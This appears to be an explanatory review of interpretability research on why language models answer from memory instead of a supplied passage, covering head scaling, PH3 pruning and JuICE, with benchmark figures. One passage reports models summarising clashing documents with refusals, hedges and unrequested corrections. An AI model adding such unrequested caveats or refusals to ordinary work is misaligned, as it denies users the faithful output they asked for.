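# Suppressing memorised answers inside language models so that they follow retrieved text

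## Why a language model may ignore the passage it is given

A large language model can answer a factual question from what it memorised in training or from the text in its prompt. Usually the two agree. But if a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital of France, a model that follows the prompt answers "Rome", while one that relies on its training ignores that statement and answers "Paris".

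Few people would complain about that answer, but answering from memory becomes a fault when the prompt holds better information, such as this week's price list, a revised drug dose, or the result of a match played after training ended. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) exists for such cases. As *LIR³AG* (2025) describes, a retriever first selects the passages in a document collection that best fit the question, and the language model then generates an answer from the question and those passages. The passages in the prompt are the retrieved context. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its trained weights (its parameters) alone. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the two support different answers, and they call an answer faithful if it agrees with the retrieved context.

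An answer can be faithful to the passage and still be wrong, as "Rome" is in the example. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models on scientific questions that take several steps to answer. An average of 6.7% of the answers that models had got right from memory became wrong when they used retrieval. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 a passage but told it to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. Anything that makes a model follow its passages more closely will also make it follow bad passages more closely, unless something else identifies them.

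Many remedies don't require locating the parts of the network that produce the memorised answer. Prompting tells the model to rely on the passage. Contrastive decoding compares next-word probabilities with and without the passage and boosts the words that the passage made more likely. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples where the passage should override its memory. Other methods find the components inside the network that promote the memorised answer and weaken their effect. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reported a comparison of methods ranging from simple prompts to interventions on the internals, and found that none was best overall.

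### How the network adds up an answer

To turn a component down, one has to know what it contributes. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, makes that fairly easy to write down. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer adds to the vector and passes it on. With h for the vector that enters a layer, the layer computes:

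h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FFN(Norm(h′))

Norm rescales the vector before each block, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes for recent models. The attention block has many heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one and adds its output to the stream. In the example, a head can carry "Rome" from the first sentence to the place where the answer starts. Researchers call such a head a context head, and a head that promotes the memorised answer a memory head. The feed-forward layer (FFN) processes one token's vector at a time, so it can use the passage only through what the heads have already copied.

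Much of the search for memorised facts has centred on the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the layer's formula is almost that of a key-value memory:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the input vector, K and V are matrices learned in training, and f is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The layer takes the dot product of the input with every key, f turns the results into coefficients, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by those coefficients: Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ. A key that responds to "the capital of France is", paired with a value that raises the score of "Paris", would amount to a stored fact. *Transformer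 Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this formula, with bias terms added. Newer models often have gated layers, which multiply each coefficient by a second number computed from the input.

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters and 4,096 keys per layer. They picked 160 keys at random, collected the 25 stretches of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the lowest layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004%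 expected by chance.

This is better evidence for stored text patterns than for stored facts, since none of these tests included a factual question. A single memory also seldom determines the output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its memories. Turning down a whole feed-forward layer therefore turns down hundreds of memories at once, many of them presumably unrelated to France. Augenstein gives another reason for caution. In work on tracing predictions back to neurons, most feed-forward neurons could be removed without changing the model's predictions much, perhaps because attention weights hold part of the knowledge.

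### Turning a component down

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. Because the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits the score into contributions from the attention blocks, the feed-forward layers and the original embedding.

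To suppress a component, the experimenter multiplies its output, which is one term of this sum, by a suppression coefficient, λ. At λ = 1 the component works as usual, at 0.5 it contributes half as much, and at 0 it contributes nothing, which researchers call zeroing or zero ablation. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a muted feed-forward layer as FF(x) = λ · f(x · Kᵀ) · V.

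An invented example shows the arithmetic. Say that a memory head adds 2.0 to the score of "Paris", a feed-forward layer adds another 1.5 to "Paris", and a context head adds 3.0 to "Rome". Nothing else in the network affects either word, and no third answer is in play. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so with the feed-forward layer at strength λ:

P(Paris) = e^(2.0 + 1.5λ) / (e^(2.0 + 1.5λ) + e^3.0)

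| λ for the feed-forward layer | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Rome" | P(Paris) | P(Rome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 44% | 56% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 27% | 73% |

The answer flips at λ = 2/3, where both words score 3.0. Even at λ = 0, "Paris" still has a probability of 27%, because the memory head continues to raise its score. A model that always outputs its highest-scoring word would answer "Rome" at both 0.5 and 0, so an experimenter who only counted answers could not tell halving the layer from removing it.

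If lowering λ on a real component turns "Paris" into "Rome", then that component influenced this answer to this prompt, but the fact may not be stored there, since the component may only pass on what an earlier layer produced. The sum also simplifies how real networks work. The step from residual stream to scores is only approximately linear, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) notes. Later layers also take the component's output as part of their input, and some of them cancel it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this in a four-layer model, where the direct contributions of components are misleading because later layers erase what earlier ones wrote. Running the whole model with the component turned down captures these indirect effects.

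Zeroing a component's output can overstate its importance. Later layers then receive an input that may be unlike anything they received in training, so removing even an irrelevant component can do damage. Replacing the output with its average over a set of reference prompts disrupts the model less. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zeroing was so disruptive that the cut-down model needed more components to preserve its performance.

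Removing a component can also understate its effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that when one attention layer was removed, another increased its effect and made up part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) treats this as a general problem for judging attention heads by removing them. In the invented example, if a later layer adds 0.6 to "Paris" once the feed-forward layer is set to zero, "Paris" ends at 40% instead of 27%, which makes the feed-forward layer look weaker than it was.

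Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat zeroing an activation, replacing it with an average and swapping in another prompt's activation as different strengths of a single intervention. The strength of zeroing varies from prompt to prompt. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's true-or-false verdict on a statement, and they weakened that signal by degrees. Of 81 downstream directions (single neurons or similar units), 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of those, 52 were what they call counterweights, which already oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. On this account, no backup part switches on. The experiments tested verdicts on single statements, not the use of retrieved passages, but in any search for memory components, the measured effect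 of removing one is the net effect after everything downstream has shifted.

### Counting faithful and memorised answers

Three measures recur in this field, and Huang and colleagues take them over from earlier work on knowledge conflicts. Context recall (ConR) is how far the model's outputs match the passage's answer. Memory recall (MemR) is how far they match the memorised answer. The memorisation ratio relates the two:

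MR = MemR / (MemR + ConR)

If a model answers 100 conflict questions and gives the passage's answer 60 times, the memorised answer 30 times and something else 10 times, context recall is 60%, memory recall is 30%, and the memorisation ratio is 30/(30 + 60), or about 33%. Suppose a suppression method changes the counts to 40, 10 and 50. The ratio improves to 20%, but the model follows the passage less often and half its answers match neither source. A fall in the memorisation ratio is therefore hard to interpret without context recall.

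### How often current models ignore the passage

Researchers have used a prompt similar to the France one since 2023. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, reran it on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt states a false capital and then asks for the real one. On average the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time. Over six kinds of fact the average was 24%, from 7% for company founders to 58% for official languages. The low figures are partly due to many of the smaller models having no memorised answer to give, since they could not name a company's founder even without a conflicting statement in the prompt. Larger models gave memorised answers more often, though this trend was much stronger in some model families than in others.

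The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt ended in a plain question and "A:", but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The form of the false information also mattered. A substitution conflict uses a single false statement, while a coherent conflict uses a whole fluent passage supporting the false answer. All 31 models followed the prompt more often when given the passage instead of the statement, by 1 to 57 percentage points.

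Large commercial models look far more compliant. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film or what genre it belongs to. Each prompt began with a sentence stating a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 repeated that answer in 94% to 100% of cases, whether the subject was obscure or famous. Llama 4 Maverick repeated it in 95% of cases for obscure subjects but 72% for famous ones. Some of this resistance should not count against the model, because a few of the randomly chosen wrong answers were absurd. One prompt named an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

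Models returned to their memorised answers under two conditions. In the first, the model answered the question without any document and then received the contradicting sentence, with its own answer still in the conversation. In the second, the prompt contained the sentence and an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge. The effect was strongest for questions about famous subjects, and the table gives the share of those questions on which each model adopted the wrong answer.

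| Model | Sentence alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 27.3% |

DeepSeek's 43.4% overstates the influence of memory, because the model gave neither answer about a quarter of the time in that condition. The last column is based on only 33 questions. Even so, the instruction clearly matters most. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five did so on essentially every question.

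Jeripity Venkata uses these conditions to explain why older studies disagree. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped names inside existing passages and found that models kept the memorised answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent, purpose-written passages and found that models followed them about 96% of the time. The proposed reason is that a swapped name clashes with the rest of its passage. The May study did not vary coherence, but the gain that Fouilhé and colleagues measured from coherent passages is consistent with this explanation. The 450 questions only partly test how models treat facts they have learned well, because the five models answered only 40% to 62% of them correctly without any document.

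Sun and colleagues also told models to use only the passage, but GPT-5.2 still scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the passage agreed with it. Some of their passages were very odd (one attributed the grooves on the Martian moon Phobos to a dance party), and the model had to write an explanation before it picked one of four options. Either feature might make a model rely more on memory than it would with a one-sentence assertion and a short answer. Repeating the passage helped in their tests, as it did for the smaller open models that Fouilhé and colleagues examined.

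All of these conflicts are artificial, which probably makes the problem look larger than it is. Augenstein describes a comparison with real text retrieved for fact-checking. Outright conflicts were rare there, and models ignored the context less than synthetic tests suggest.

Other tasks reveal failures that question answering misses. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose main claim either agreed or clashed with what the models had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 66.7% of the clashing documents as written, against 99% of the agreeing ones. When it reasoned step by step first, the figure fell to 10.3% for clashing documents but also to 42.4% for agreeing ones, so the conflict alone cannot account for the drop. The gap between the two kinds of document grew with model size and with preference training, which teaches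 a model to favour some answers over others. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, preference training widened the gap from 4.2 to 31.2 points. Many of the failures were refusals, hedges or added corrections. These look more like trained caution than a memorised fact overriding the document, so there is little reason to expect that suppressing memorised answers would fix them.

Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took Wikipedia passages on famous topics and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure of the text and the questions. All nine models tested did worse on reasoning questions about the invented versions, by as much as 15.7 points on one type of question, but their wrong answers were rarely the ones that were true of the original passage. Memory recall counts only memorised answers,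 so it would miss almost all of these errors.

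## Switching off the attention heads that recall memorised answers

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, introduced the false-capital test and used it to look for the attention heads responsible for each kind of answer. They mixed up the capitals of 248 countries and territories to make 62,992 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They counted a reply containing "London" as following the prompt and one containing "Warsaw" as memorised. Models gave the memorised capital more often when the country appeared often in their training data, and when the false capital was a well-known one such as Beijing. When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test, they found the effect of country frequency in 17 of their 31 models but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

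### Scaling a single head

A word's final score is a sum, so Yu and colleagues could calculate how much each head's output at the last token of the prompt added directly to the scores of "Warsaw" and "London". The difference shows which answer the head favours. They did this for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 24 layers, using 100 prompts on which the model had given the memorised capital and 100 on which it had given the one stated in the prompt. The heads' roles varied between batches of prompts, but a few heads consistently favoured the same type of answer. From these, they picked the memory head and the context head that flipped the most answers when scaled.

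They scaled a head by multiplying its value vectors (the information it copies) by a factor λ, which scales the head's output by the same amount. The best setting for the memory head was λ = −0.7. A negative λ reverses a head's output instead of switching it off. In the France example from the previous section, a memory head that normally adds 2.0 to the score of "Paris" would subtract 1.4.

On the full set of prompts, this one change raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. About a third of the gain came from replies that had previously given neither city. Most of those had only repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The change also raised the number of replies beginning with "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 to 57,440, nearly all of them ending in the city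 stated in the prompt. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model had shifted towards copying the prompt, which is a broader change than suppressing a memorised capital.

The other settings had smaller effects. Scaling up the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Scaling up the context head raised the share of answers that followed the prompt by 12 percentage points, but the model still gave the memorised capitals of frequently mentioned countries. Reversing the memory head removed this effect of frequency.

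Attention heads move information between tokens, but their weights also transform what they move, so a head can recall a fact. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in GPT-2 small that produces some capital cities when it receives only the embedding of a country, before any feed-forward layer has processed it. That head's weights therefore hold part of the mapping from countries to capitals. A second head in the same model carries the country's name to the final position but can't turn it into a capital.

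The memory head in Pythia-1.4b seems similarly specialised. Yu and colleagues decomposed its weights and found that many of the words it promotes most strongly are geographical, such as "Naples", "Korea" and "Ecuador". They then scaled the same head by the same factor on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, with prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". Memorised answers became rarer, but so did answers that followed the prompt, and more replies were invalid. When they used a different sample of capital prompts to choose the head, they got one in layer 11 that had a similar effect on capitals but no recognisable theme. At least two heads could therefore be called the memory head, and choosing either would reveal little about facts outside geography.

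The size of the effect is also less remarkable than it looks, because changing the prompt can shift answers as much. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of answers that followed the statement rose from 29% to 93%. The same text had the opposite effect on many Qwen3 and Ministral models, so adding it isn't a remedy, but the result shows how easily these older models switch from one answer to the other.

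### Tracing the answer through GPT-2 XL

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, turned the idea into a pruning method that removes dozens of heads at once, called PH3 (Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing). Before removing any heads, they traced how two models arrive at an answer. They focused on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads (25 in each of 48 layers), and GPT-J showed similar trends. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt contained no false statement, so that the false context always contradicted an answer the model had memorised.

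In their first experiment, they divided the prompt into six parts: the country, the relation ("capital of") and the false capital in the statement; the country and the relation in the question; and the last token, where the answer starts. For one part at a time, they zeroed the entire output of the feed-forward or attention blocks in a window of about five neighbouring layers and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. Removing early feed-forward layers had a large effect, while removing late ones had little or none. For the last token, the attention blocks in the middle and late layers were crucial.

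Jin and colleagues then checked where the answer first becomes readable. They multiplied each block's output at the last token by the vocabulary matrix and counted how often the top word was the model's final answer. It matched far more often for attention blocks than for feed-forward layers, mainly in layers 24 to 48. They concluded that early feed-forward layers enrich the representation of words such as "France", and that later attention heads extract the answer from it. This is compatible with the view that feed-forward layers store facts, since the heads may be extracting information that those layers added.

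The result for late feed-forward layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the other 43 layers can compensate when five are knocked out. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the name of the person being given something. The model still did well when they removed any single feed-forward layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all the feed-forward layers after the first. The vocabulary test also misses indirect effects through later layers.

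Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained GPT-2 XL further on invented biographies that contradicted each other, for example about which university a person attended, so that both answers came from memory. Attention blocks again contributed more than feed-forward layers, and again mostly in the late layers (21 to 47), though this measurement also relied on reading components through the vocabulary matrix. Replacing the output of the most effective single attention layer changed the answer in only 23.5% of cases, so no single layer determines the outcome of these conflicts.

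Next, Jin and colleagues looked at where the last token gets its information. They set its attention weights to one part of the prompt to zero in a window of about nine layers, so that no head in those layers could carry information from that part to the answer. Blocking the relation in the question reduced the probability of the model's answer in the early to middle layers, and blocking the country in the question did so slightly later, so the model collects information from the question first.

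The conflict appears in the middle to late layers. When the model was about to give the memorised answer, blocking its attention to the false capital made that answer more likely, while blocking its attention to the country in the false statement made it less likely. So in "The capital of France is Rome", the model copies "Rome" from the last word, but "France" also helps it recall "Paris", the answer the sentence was meant to override.

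With a true statement added next to the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the memorised answer 97.6% of the time, but blocking connections showed that it now copied "Paris" from the true statement instead of recalling it from "France". The same answer can therefore depend on different connections in different prompts, which matters for any method that selects heads using a single type of prompt.

### Scoring each head

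Jin and colleagues first used gradients to move from blocks to individual heads. They multiplied each head's output by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that output, which estimates how sensitive the prediction is to the head. They did this once with the memorised answer as the target and once with the passage's answer, then subtracted one score from the other to see which answer the head mattered more for. The top 5% of heads for memory mainly wrote the memorised answer into the last token, while the top 5% for context mainly wrote the passage's answer.

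Jin and colleagues nevertheless replaced this score for pruning, because a gradient mixes the influence of the chosen head with that of others. They turned to path patching, a technique that Wang and colleagues introduced and that Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended to any set of routes through a network. PH3 uses three runs of the model to score a head:

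1. Run the conflict prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run a corrupted copy of the prompt, in which a placeholder for an unknown word replaces the false capital, and again record every head.
3. Run the original prompt again with every head held at its output from the first run, except for the head being scored, which gets its output from the second run.

Any change in the answer between the first and third runs must come from that one head. With a_c for the answer in the context and a_m for the memorised answer, the context score of head h is an average over prompts:

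S_c(h) = E[(P(a_c) − P(a_m)) − (P′(a_c) − P′(a_m))]

P is the probability in the first run and P′ the probability in the third. For example, suppose the model gives "Rome" 60% and "Paris" 30% in the first run. If patching one head changes these to 45% and 40%, the head scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so it normally helps "Rome". If patching another head changes them to 70% and 22%, it scores 0.30 − 0.48 = −0.18, so it normally works against "Rome". The memory score swaps the two answers in the formula and uses a corrupted prompt in which the placeholder replaces the country instead of the false capital.

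PH3 scores each head while holding the other heads fixed, which isolates the head's own contribution but misses its effects through later heads. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found four heads that matter mainly because they change where later heads attend. Heads of this kind would appear unimportant under PH3's scoring.

### Which heads PH3 removes

To favour the passage, PH3 ranks all heads by context score and zeroes those with the lowest scores. To favour memory, it does the same with memory scores. In both cases it removes the heads that most hurt the answer being promoted, not the heads that score highest on the opposite measure.

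The context score depends on how a head's output changes when the false capital disappears from the prompt. A head that promotes "Paris" equally strongly in both cases scores zero, because patching it changes nothing. The lowest scores go to heads that suppress "Rome" specifically when "Rome" is in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found two heads of this kind in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and suggest that they help the model hedge. PH3 may therefore favour the passage partly by removing heads that suppress copying, so a good result doesn't prove that it has removed the heads that recall the memorised answer. The labels are also disputed, because *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that highly influential heads can promote both answers at once.

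Jin and colleagues tried setting k, the share of heads to remove, to 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9% and 15% on 200 development examples. Removing 5% usually worked well for the conflict tasks. That is 60 heads in GPT-2 XL and about 50 in LLaMA2-7B.

The method scores heads by swapping their outputs but removes them by setting their outputs to zero, which is a cruder intervention. Other heads may also compensate for the removed ones. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that started copying names only after the usual heads were removed. Path patching would miss such backups because it keeps all other heads fixed. Only testing the pruned model can show whether the pruning worked.

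### Results on capitals

Jin and colleagues compared PH3 with three alternatives. The simplest was a prompt telling the model to answer from the context and ignore its memory. The other two were contrastive decoding and pruning with the gradient scores instead of path patching. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage, followed by the percentage that matched memory.

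| Method (aim: follow the passage) | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.8 / 59.2 | 62.5 / 37.5 | 53.7 / 46.3 |
| Prompt | 87.5 / 9.3 | 64.5 / 31.9 | 96.6 / 3.2 |
| Contrastive decoding | 65.6 / 25.0 | 89.9 / 2.5 | 95.5 / 1.4 |
| Pruning by gradient | 49.0 / 44.4 | 88.3 / 6.1 | 63.2 / 23.6 |
| PH3 | 68.9 / 27.5 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 97.4 / 1.6 |
| PH3 and prompt | 95.1 / 3.6 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 98.8 / 0.4 |

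PH3 raised the average share of answers that followed the passage from 50.3% to 88.8% across the eight models tested. Few answers matched neither the passage nor the model's memorised answer, except in Pythia-6.9B, where about 12% did. Gradient pruning averaged only about 55%, which supports the choice of path patching.

The prompt is a stronger baseline, averaging about 85% over the same eight models, less than four points below PH3 alone. The prompt did better than PH3 in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-12B and LLaMA2-13B, while PH3 was far ahead in GPT-J and clearly ahead in Pythia-6.9B and OPT-1.3B. Using both together averaged about 98%, which suggests that pruning is more useful as an addition to a prompt than as a replacement. Current commercial models might not gain even that benefit, because the five that Jeripity Venkata tested already followed the document on essentially every question when told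 to use nothing else.

PH3 had a much clearer advantage at making models answer from memory. When Jin and colleagues pruned the heads with the lowest memory scores, the average share of memorised answers rose from 49.7% to 93.7%. It reached 97.9% in GPT-2 XL, 93.3% in GPT-J and 98.1% in LLaMA2-7B. A prompt telling the models to use their memory and ignore the context instead reduced memorised answers, from 59.2% to 12.5% in GPT-2 XL and to about 21% on average across the eight models. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions, which may be why the prompt failed. Contrastive decoding cannot be compared here because it only strengthens the influence of the context.

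Yu and colleagues had found this direction difficult and wondered whether feed-forward layers were the obstacle. PH3 reached high rates by changing only attention heads, so feed-forward layers can't have been much of an obstacle on this task. The two results aren't fully comparable, though. Yu and colleagues kept all their countries, including obscure ones whose capitals a small model may never have learned, while Jin and colleagues kept only capitals that the model knew. Scaling up one memory head is also a different operation from removing dozens of heads that interfere with recall.

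Jin and colleagues report that the heads they identified using questions about capital cities also shifted answers about other relations and answers based on document-style passages. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn against assuming such transfer, because an explanation of a network that is accurate on one dataset generally fails on another.

### Results on retrieved passages

In an experiment closer to real retrieval, Jin and colleagues gave the model 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real search queries, along with the top five retrieved passages for each. They made sure that at least one passage per question was relevant. They measured recall, which here means how often the model's reply contained the correct answer. They usually removed 3% of the heads they had scored on capitals.

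| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| Prompt | 47.6% | 57.4% | 54.1% |
| Contrastive decoding | 44.5% | 55.0% | 50.2% |
| PH3, 1% of heads | 47.1% | 57.5% | 53.5% |
| PH3, 3% of heads | 52.2% | 58.6% | 55.4% |
| PH3, 5% of heads | 49.4% | 56.3% | 54.0% |
| PH3, 3% of heads, and prompt | 54.0% | 59.6% | 56.7% |

The paper's headline result is an average recall gain of 6.2% (in percentage points), which matches the figure for PH3 combined with the prompt. PH3 alone gained 4.8 points on average and the prompt alone 2.4, so pruning added about 3.7 points to the prompt's gain. GPT-2 XL benefited most.

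These are useful gains from a method that needs no training, but they are hard to attribute to suppressed memories. The questions weren't chosen because the passages conflicted with the model's memory, and many replies may have been wrong for other reasons, such as the model using the wrong one of the five passages. Recall scores also count correct answers whether they come from the passages or from memory. Pruning could have helped simply by making the model copy more from its prompt.

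In all three models, removing 5% of the heads gave worse results than removing 3%. Some of the extra heads were evidently useful for this task, even though removing 5% usually worked well on the conflict tasks.

### What else the removed heads might do

Jin and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. The task is to recall a single attribute, usually one or two words long, with no irrelevant information in the context and no need to combine the context with memory. They also note that memory and context heads may have other jobs, such as helping the model relate distant parts of a text, and that they did not test how pruning affects the model's other abilities. The models are also old, with GPT-2 XL dating from 2019 and the newest two, from the LLaMA2 family, from 2023.

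Later work suggests that the side effects depend heavily on which heads one removes. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained an on-off gate for each head, penalising both worse text prediction and heads left on. On Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity (lower means better next-token prediction) improved from 10.08 to 9.16. The number of training passages that it completed word for word from their first 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473.

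Removing 729 heads at random reduced the number of completed passages even further, to 330 on average, but raised perplexity to 146.82. A badly damaged model can't recite anything, so a drop in memorised output is weak evidence of success unless the model still works. There is limited evidence that models pruned with PH3 do, because they still gave the supplied passage's answer on most prompts.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the improvement from the gates on the kind of text they had used to choose the heads, so the improvement doesn't show that other abilities survived. Reciting a training passage is also different from recalling a capital city. When they trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the gates switched off 558 heads, a different set from before, and recitation again fell sharply. They infer that memorised text is spread across many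 heads, which fits poorly with the idea of a small group of memory heads, at least for recitation.

Zheng and Shi (2026) report more encouraging results on the opposite problem, in which a model copies irrelevant words from earlier in the prompt. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, they removed heads that do this copying, using 19 types of relation between words. Their tests suggest that removing a shared set of heads can reduce harmful copying without losing the model's ability to complete ordinary relations and make simple use of context. Because these heads copy from the prompt, the result is more relevant to PH3's setting for favouring memory than to its setting for favouring the passage.

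PH3 removes far fewer heads than Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did, but its rule for choosing them includes no penalty for worse text prediction. It could therefore remove a head that makes the false capital less likely in these prompts, even if that head is essential for something else.

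## Attention heads that serve both memory and passage

PH3 scores heads on one kind of prompt and removes the same heads for every prompt. This works only if heads keep their roles when the prompt changes. Li and colleagues found that some heads change roles, and designed JuICE (Just Run Twice) to account for this.

They wrote test prompts for six kinds of fact: capitals, official languages, company founders, company headquarters, book authors and athletes' sports. Each fact comes in three versions: a clean prompt that only asks for the fact, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict. One coherent passage describes Beijing as the capital of France and a city of vibrant culture and historical landmarks, using the name three times. Fouilhé and colleagues later reused these prompts to test 31 models.

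### The same head can help either answer

Li and colleagues first tested Gemma, a small open model with 26 layers, on capitals it knew. Working on one layer at a time, they zeroed the attention block, the feed-forward block or both, and measured how the probability of the memorised capital changed. Nearly every removal made the memorised capital less likely on clean prompts and more likely on coherent conflicts, while results on substitution conflicts were mixed. Only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block, when removed alone, raised the probability of the memorised capital on all three versions of the prompt. Removing both blocks of a layer never did.

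This pattern alone doesn't show that components switch roles. Gemma can produce every capital in this set from memory, but it gives the memorised capital in only about 1% of coherent conflicts. Almost any damage to the network will lower a probability that starts near its maximum and raise one that starts near zero.

Individual heads provide better evidence. The table shows the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the passage's answer under substitution conflicts, and how much the probability of each answer changed.

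| Head removed | Substitution: passage's answer | Substitution: memorised answer | Coherent: passage's answer | Coherent: memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these "context heads". The label is confusing because, under substitution conflicts, removing them makes the model more likely to give the passage's answer, as removing memory heads does. Under coherent conflicts, removing two of the four still has this effect, but removing the other two has the opposite effect. Removing head 3 in layer 9 made the passage's answer more likely when the false claim was a single sentence and less likely when it was a full passage. Anyone who chose heads on substitution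 conflicts alone would therefore remove two heads that help the model follow coherent passages. About half of the probability that the passage's answer lost went to the memorised answer, which suggests that these two heads do help the model follow the passage and that removing them didn't just scramble the output.

The paper calls this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. On this view, a head can carry both kinds of information, and its input determines which kind affects the answer.

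The experiment doesn't show what makes a head change its role. The coherent prompts are more persuasive than the substitution prompts, but they are also longer, repeat the false answer and word the question differently. Repetition alone can have a large effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model they tested followed it 85% to 97% of the time. The table also covers only four heads, in one model, on one kind of fact.

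### Removing more heads can undo the gain

Next, Li and colleagues tested whether the gains from removing single heads add up when the heads are removed together. They tried to recover the memorised capital under coherent conflicts, where its probability started at 0.03. They used a small part of the data to rank heads by how much removing each one helped, then removed the top heads together on the remaining prompts. Removing the best head raised the probability to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the seven extra heads had helped when removed alone.

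The likely cause is that later heads read what earlier heads have written to the residual stream. Each head's score is measured while all the other heads work normally. Removing an earlier head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

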